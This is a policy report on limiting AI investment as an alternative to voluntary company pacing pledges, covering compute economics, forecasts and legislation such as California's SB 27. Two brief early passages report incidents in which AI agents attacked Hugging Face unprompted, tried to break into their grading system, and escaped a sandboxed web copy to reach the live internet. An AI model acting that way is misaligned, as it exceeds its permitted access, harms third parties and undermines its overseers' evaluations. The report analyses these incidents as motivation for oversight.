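# Restricting Investment in AI Research as an Alternative to Company Pacing Commitments

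## What AI companies have promised on pace, and why some want limits on money instead

Restricting investment in AI research means limiting its funding to slow the development of AI. A government might cap spending, tax it, tighten credit rules, ban the construction of data centres or cut public research funds. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, but they favoured a different approach, and some made promises about the pace of their own work. The case for restricting investment rests largely on doubts about whether companies can keep such promises.

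### Basic terms

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs better. In pretraining, the initial stage, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages use compute, the processing power needed to train, test or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers have to buy or rent the chips that supply compute, so it makes up a large part of their spending.

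Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building more capable successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described degrees of it in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

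Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems of a given capability. A company can do that while still training models. A pacing commitment is a company's promise to slow, delay or set conditions on its development of more capable models. The alternative approach would restrict AI investment, which is money that outside investors, lenders, governments or the companies themselves commit to building or improving AI.

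### The calls and promises of 2026

Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. The company called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier work. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

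In July, employees across the industry published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after its release and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*); the total later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and signing committed no company to anything. They wanted the option of gaining time later, arguing that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier at once.

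Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models do show the relevant failures, and he argued that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

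The essay's plan had three steps, and in September Anthropic committed itself to only one, embedded evaluators. These evaluators come from outside organisations, have ongoing access much like an employee's, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. The commitment did not limit the company's speed. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Under democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Under global coordination, democratic governments would seek similar understandings with authoritarian ones.

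Two rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*, Yahoo News). Neither attached a date or a measure to that goal.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A broader pause followed in September, the second in three months by the count of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It was prompted by an incident on September 20, when an agent training on search tasks, given only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models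 until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Public products kept running, and OpenAI did not rule out further temporary pauses, according to the Beijing Business Daily (北京商报), *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

This kind of pause is more like an accident investigation than a slowdown policy. OpenAI paused because a control had failed, set the conditions for restarting, and decided itself when it had met them.

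Evidence released on November 5 indicated that Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked everyone to slow down, was speeding up. The evaluation nonprofit METR had interviewed staff and reviewed internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers believed that much of the gain came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

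In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking on its own. The table compares the principles with these steps, using the passages that Lifland quotes and the accounts in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

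| Principle | What Amodei asked the law to require | Nearest step by Anthropic itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes its own risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test frontier models | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved; limited internal use of one model pending more tests |
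| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer admits them | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future models; an agency may lengthen it | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Government can block training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January |

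Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), security and monitoring. In every row where both columns contain a number, the voluntary figure is much smaller.

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate how much delay these steps would cause. If a 60 to 90 day wait applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks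 this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are highly uncertain and all depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. It makes sense that the waiting periods have larger effects, because they recur with every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it.

Amodei sees the delay differently. According to Rojas, he expects the continuing research to recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right. Amodei is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, while Lifland is measuring how much later dangerous AI arrives, and a pause can have a large effect on the first but little on the second.

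### Why one company's promise is fragile

Competition limits what a single company can achieve by pausing. If the leader stops and its rivals carry on, they catch up after a period roughly equal to its lead, then advance the frontier without it. With leads of a few months, a lone pause delays the frontier by a few months at most. The July signatories recognised this problem. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

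That unwillingness need not come from greed. Roger Dearnaley explained the reasoning with rough numbers in a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In his example, a company believes things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, so stopping is worthwhile only if others are likely to follow. As an illustration, suppose the chance would be 90 per cent if everyone stopped, and let *q* be the probability that the others follow. Stopping beats continuing when 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.8, which means that *q* must exceed two thirds. Few executives could be that confident about their competitors. The same argument works for any company that trusts itself more than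 it trusts the rest, and presumably most of them do.

Investors are a second source of pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. The November sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic now owes its new shareholders growth, and so far its growth has come from better models.

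The stock market's first reaction does not support this worry very well. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. One day's price proves little, since other news may have moved it. The announcement also withdrew no existing product and postponed one training run by weeks. A year's delay while a rival sold a better model would be a much harder test of investors' support. Amodei can also cite earlier sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports his defence that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and at other times doesn't.

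Pacing commitments are also hard to verify. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap in the schedule. Anthropic, for example, might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its compute to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A reply suggested that an employee would expose such a public deception. That may be true, but it depends on someone being brave enough to speak out, and it would not help in the subtler case where a company delays something it was in no hurry to begin.

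Even inspectors whom a company invites in cannot report everything they see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, and even the right one for a policy of slowing down, but the public still gets METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them. In September, Amodei conceded a related point about Anthropic's own long safety reports, in a line that Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

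Finally, a company can revise its own promises, and outsiders cannot enforce them. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment. The November steps are not yet formal, though Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but only the company would decide whether it had reached that conclusion. This discretion can also favour caution. Amodei said that the company would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January.

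### The companies' reply

Amodei proposes coordination among companies and does not claim that their individual promises are enough. He argues that if all frontier developers slow down together, none of them loses its place to a competitor, and the United States need not lose its lead either. He acknowledges that some agreements between companies face legal obstacles and would need government help. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

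The proposed way to check these promises is to use embedded evaluators. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes three public measures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, which would be a real improvement on press statements. METR's experience suggests that this kind of access is useful but limited. METR could not publish much of what it saw, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Such an evaluator can expose a broken promise, but it cannot make a rival adopt the same promise or stop a company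 from openly dropping one.

Amodei also argues that good conduct spreads, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but considers it a bad trade. By Amodei's own account, the method works best for the company in front, and staying in front speeds up the whole field, so pursuing the race to the top also means joining the race to build more powerful AI. Karpf objects to having the industry police its own speed at all.

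People disagree less about whether laws are needed than about what those laws should regulate. The July signatories asked for government help, and Amodei wants binding federal rules that leave states free to set stricter ones. He would regulate particular models, through tests, waiting periods and the power to block them. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Both approaches require someone to look inside the company and judge what a model can do or what a computer is being used for.

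### Acting on the money

None of the steps that Anthropic or OpenAI took in 2026 reduced the money available to them. Anthropic raised its $81 billion eleven days before it announced the delay, and it remained free to spend that money on chips and researchers for the run after the delayed one. The alternative is to limit the money directly. Every frontier developer needs it, including those that have promised nothing, and public authorities already have some power to monitor and block much of it through banks, stock exchanges, tax returns and building permits. A legal limit at those points would apply to rivals at the same time, and no chief executive could withdraw it.

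## How investment turns into AI progress

Money affects AI capability only through what it buys: chips, buildings, electricity, data and people's time. Some of these purchases improve a model within months, while others take years. Models would keep improving even on a constant budget, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. The effect of a limit on AI investment therefore depends on what share of progress comes from rising spending.

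### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

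Customers, investors and lenders supply this money. The $81 billion from Anthropic's November share sale would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but less than one year if Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling annually. A company whose costs grow that fast must keep raising money from investors and lenders unless its revenue grows about as fast. A cap on outside funding would quickly limit such a company, but would limit it less the more it earned from customers.

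Of the things AI investment buys, data centres take the longest to deliver. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a government froze new investment commitments but let builders finish existing projects, data centres of this size would keep opening for about two years.

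A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, running experiments and training the models it will release. Training those models takes a small share. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that it uses a tenth of all research compute, based on evidence that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The largest training runs usually last three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

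| What the money buys | Recent figure | Time before it affects capability |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Largest known site equals 1.5 million H100 chips | About two years to build, plus training time |
| Chips | Computing power sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year | Months, if a powered building is ready for them |
| Large training runs | Cost per run grows 3.5-fold a year | Three to four months, then reinforcement learning |
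| Experiments | Perhaps nine tenths of research compute | Months, since a new method usually waits for the next large run |
| Staff | OpenAI's headcount has grown about 1.6-fold a year | At least as long as the experiments they run |
| Training data | Billions of dollars a year at OpenAI and Anthropic | Until the next training run |

### Effective compute

Researchers combine spending, hardware and methods in a single quantity called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a company that adopts it has three times as much effective compute as before, on the same chips. By definition:

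**effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

The growth rates of the three factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's direct measurement of about fivefold (90 per cent range four to six).

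Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives two other figures, a threefold yearly gain among open models and a guess of fourfold by Amodei. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, put the rate at about tenfold a year when reinforcement learning and other later training are included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

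The table combines Epoch AI's rates for spending and chips with four values for algorithmic efficiency. It compares how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes if training budgets keep growing and if a law freezes them.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute growth, spending rising | Effective compute growth, spending frozen | Years to 1,000-fold, rising | Years to 1,000-fold, frozen | Delay in years |
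|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 10.4× | 3.0× | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 3× (older estimates) | 15.6× | 4.5× | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 52× | 15× | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 261× | 75× | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The number of years is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. With a threefold gain in efficiency, for example, it is 2.5 years when spending rises (6.91 ÷ 2.75) and 4.6 years when it does not (6.91 ÷ 1.50). Depending on the efficiency rate, the same freeze could delay progress by more than three years or less than five months, and nobody knows the rate well enough to rule out either.

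A one-time cut achieves much less than a freeze because rapid growth soon replaces the lost compute. If every training budget halved tomorrow and then resumed its usual growth, effective compute would permanently lag its old path by about three months at the threefold rate and about two months at the tenfold rate.

### How a fixed dollar cap erodes

Suppose a law bars companies from spending more than $1 billion on a training run. As chips and methods improve, the most capable model a company can legally train for that sum gets better every year. A legislature that wanted to keep capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap.

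| Years after the law | Computation that $1 billion buys | Effective compute, 3× efficiency gain | Cap needed to hold it still | Effective compute, 10× efficiency gain | Cap needed to hold it still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | $1 billion | 1× | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.5× | 4.5× | $224 million | 15× | $67 million |
| 2 | 2.2× | 20× | $50 million | 222× | $4.5 million |
| 3 | 3.3× | 89× | $11 million | 3,308× | $0.3 million |

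Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars. Inflation would also tighten an investment cap set in current dollars, but only by a few per cent a year, which is small compared with the gains in chip performance per dollar.

The cap would still slow the companies it covers. After three years of spending growing 3.5-fold a year, an unrestricted company would spend 43 times as much on a training run as a capped one, and the gap would widen every year. A fixed cap is reasonable for a government that wants to gain time, but a poor choice for one that wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability from ever being developed.

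Restricting investment is even less effective at keeping that capability from latecomers. In the high estimate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the compute needed to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached halves every two months. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion would cost about $11 million a year later. Part of this fall probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which would become less useful if the frontier stopped moving. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that under any restriction, the compute that escapes the limit becomes steadily more powerful as methods improve. Governments can find large stocks of chips far more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

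### Better methods also need compute

All these calculations treat improvements in algorithmic efficiency as independent of spending. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which cost money. If a spending limit also reduces those experiments, it would delay progress by more than the table shows.

Whitfill and his co-authors built a model around this point. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task, counted in the time a human would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, time horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

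d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, β represents how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ represents how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. That rate stays steady only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Algorithmic progress then depends on growth in compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, and time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

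Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same methods but differ in size. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They did not call the evidence decisive, because it came from only two families and the line levelled off somewhat at the top.

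They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, reported in the press in September 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. When the team assumed diminishing returns to compute, which the levelling off suggests is possible, the delay to a week-long horizon rose from two years to seven.

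A spending freeze would be a sharper slowdown than the one they studied. At Epoch AI's rates, it would reduce compute growth from 5.2-fold a year to the 1.49-fold that comes from better chips, which is 24 per cent of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If the proportionality holds, the seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 29 months, and a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take about 10 years with an initial threefold efficiency gain, compared with 4.6 years in the earlier table. With an initial tenfold gain, it would take about 7 years instead of 2.6.

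Progress depends on researchers' ideas as well as on computers. In an appendix the team added staff to the equation, using estimates for OpenAI that gave labour about two thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent rather than 50. The difference matters more for a complete freeze. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the same estimates imply that progress would run at about a third of its old pace instead of a quarter. A cap on all spending would presumably stop the hiring too, whereas a cap on chips alone might encourage it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

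Experiments with older algorithms suggest that better methods also depend on money because some of their gains appear only with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding everything else they found in the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the missing gain appeared only as they increased the compute. In a comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP, the scale of much larger models, gives a more than 20,000-fold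 advantage.

On this account, the industry made a few very good discoveries, and their benefits grew each year as it spent more on compute. Part of what looked like steady progress from new algorithms was old ones becoming more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A freeze would therefore reduce measured algorithmic progress even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

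The result is extrapolated a long way, though. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the scale it is extended to. Ho also pointed out in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits badly with any theory that ties progress tightly to scale. He thought better data was the more likely explanation.

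Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested that idea by pairing each year's public model designs with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12-fold and six years of better designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for frontier models. The difference may arise because many improvements help only at large scale, and xAI's Grok 4 used some fifty million times as much compute as these experiments. Patel and Han think the main value of better designs has been to make very large training runs possible. Progress from cleaning and selecting data seems more likely to survive a spending freeze, because researchers can test much of it on small models.

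### Existing chips and AI researchers

Holding chip spending at today's level would also slow progress less than the identity implies. Existing chips would stay in place, and sales have grown so fast that this stock is small compared with annual purchases. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and no chips retire, everything sold so far equals only about 13 months of purchases at today's rate. If spending then stopped growing but each dollar kept buying 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, the total stock would still grow 2.1-fold in the first year, compared with 2.5-fold without the freeze, then 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. These figures are approximate, since sales grew even faster in 2023 and old chips do wear out, but they suggest that a spending freeze would be barely noticeable in its first year, and that only a ban on new chips or a limit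 on their use would act immediately.

AI's growing part in research is a greater uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded it. Their model assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, and they wrote that the forecasts hold only until AI systems can sustain rapid software progress by themselves. If a company's models do the research, each improvement in efficiency also lets it run more or better AI researchers for the same money. If total compute stays fixed and research effort grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* varies with *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates when λ/β is greater than 1 and slows when it is less. The team used an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, just below the threshold.

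A spending limit would be considerably more effective because experiments would still need chips. If labour carries two thirds of the weight and compute the rest, the relevant number becomes 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and progress on frozen compute slows over time instead of exploding. Neither result is secure. Epoch AI reports that many estimates of λ/β assume efficiency gains of only threefold a year, and correcting that would raise them. It also warns that most of the estimates ignore the dependence on scale, and accounting for that would lower them.

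Direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is mixed. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of pace in a year, suggests a large effect. In a July METR *Note*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers, citing the fact that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller sign of higher output at OpenAI, where the share of working days on which contributors to its coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, and the think tank IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

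The same amount of money is buying more AI labour, even without smarter models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents become the main researchers, a forecast based on the price of training would underestimate how much research a capped budget can fund.

### The faster pretraining gains of 2026

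In November OpenAI published the best evidence so far on whether progress still tracks spending. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the company's internal record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

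The size of the jump depends on how one draws the lines, and METR puts it at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The contrast at OpenAI is partly due to slow earlier progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and mentions a concern that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have distorted the comparison.

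A sevenfold change is too abrupt to explain if progress simply follows the growth of compute. AI may have begun to find better training methods, in which case the forecasts by Whitfill and his co-authors may already be out of date. gw proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its staff kept making discoveries and its stock of chips grew. In this account, when OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, its models benefited from two years of research and unused compute all at once. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 would leave time for a few large, partly overlapping training runs of three to four months each. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and that is reasonable because it requires no new kind of progress.

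The two explanations have different consequences for a spending limit. If AI is finding the improvements, a company can advance quickly on a budget that does not grow. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, money still drives progress, but with a delay of up to two years. Other companies may have similar backlogs, and a freeze might not have much effect until they had used them up.

Pretraining loss also does not measure a large part of what money buys. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch AI's capability index, as the scale suggests, reinforcement learning and related methods added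 about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break to match the one in pretraining. METR's researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays the same. A limit on pretraining loss would not prevent such gains, and Lorica notes that it would give developers a reason to put more into reinforcement learning. A limit on total spending would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, because they run on the same chips.

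## Ways to limit private investment in AI

No detailed bill to cap AI investment appears to exist. American lawmakers have proposed taxing AI and halting data centre construction, but mostly to protect jobs or the environment or to keep electricity bills down. People who want slower AI development have mostly asked for rules on compute and models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, recommends four options, none of which limits funding. It lists taxes and limits on the supply of compute only as other possible measures.

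In November, CASSE, a group that campaigns against endless economic growth, came closest to publicly calling for outside limits in place of company promises. Its article, which the website Resilience republished as *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), notes that company heads are announcing they will pace and regulate themselves, and proposes a "Limits to AI Act" instead. The article mentions the danger of losing control of AI, but its case also relies on data centres' energy use, water use and pollution.

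The table compares five instruments. A "reconstruction" is a design pieced together from similar existing rules, not a published proposal.

| Instrument | Who must obey | What triggers it | What it cuts | Earliest effect on capability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | AI developers | Yearly AI spending reaches a set sum | The whole AI budget | Months, if the ceiling is below current spending | Reconstruction; a Californian bill has a spending test |
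| Tax | Developers, AI sellers or data-centre operators | A sale, a chip purchase or the use of electricity | Part of the money left for research | Months, but tiny at the proposed rates | Several federal bills |
| Finance rules | Banks, insurers, stock exchanges | A loan, bond or share sale that funds AI | Outside capital | When the developer's cash runs short | Reconstruction |
| Data-centre moratorium | Builders and operators | Construction of a large site | The step from money to compute | Months if work under way must stop, otherwise about two years | Federal bill, New York order, local bans |
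| Divestment | Nobody, since investors volunteer | A decision by a fund's trustees | Money from some investors | The next share or bond sale, if at all | Reconstruction |

### A ceiling on a company's AI spending

A spending ceiling would limit how much a company could spend on developing AI each year, whatever the source of the money. Large developers would file audited accounts of their spending on chips, rented compute, researchers and data. A company about to pass the limit would have to postpone a training run, cut back its experiments or hire fewer people. The regulator could set the same limit for every company or freeze each company's spending at the previous year's level. A freeze is easier to introduce because no company has to cut its spending, but the company with the biggest budget would keep its advantage.

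California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closest to this design. State Senator Josh Becker's bill is one of a group of AI bills that lawmakers introduced on the first day of the new legislative session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) explains how the bill would work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the paper, support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

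SB 27 would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending threshold is low for the leading developers. Anthropic spends about $1 billion on compute every nine days, including the cost of serving customers. From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its compute that a covered developer could use for frontier research, but it currently leaves that percentage blank.

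SB 27 therefore uses spending to decide which companies must comply, but limits the share of their compute that they can use for research. If lawmakers set that share at 30 per cent, a company with 100 units of compute could use 30 for research, and 60 if it doubled its compute. A spending ceiling would cap the research budget at a fixed sum, however fast the rest of the business grew.

The weaknesses that Lifland and his co-authors found in SB 27 would also affect a true spending ceiling. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might avoid the rule by doing its research on smaller models. It might also leave some research to a start-up, which would record the costs in its own accounts. Independent checks on how companies report their use of compute would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The fines could reach $1 million per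 violation per day, or a percentage of global revenue if that is more, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

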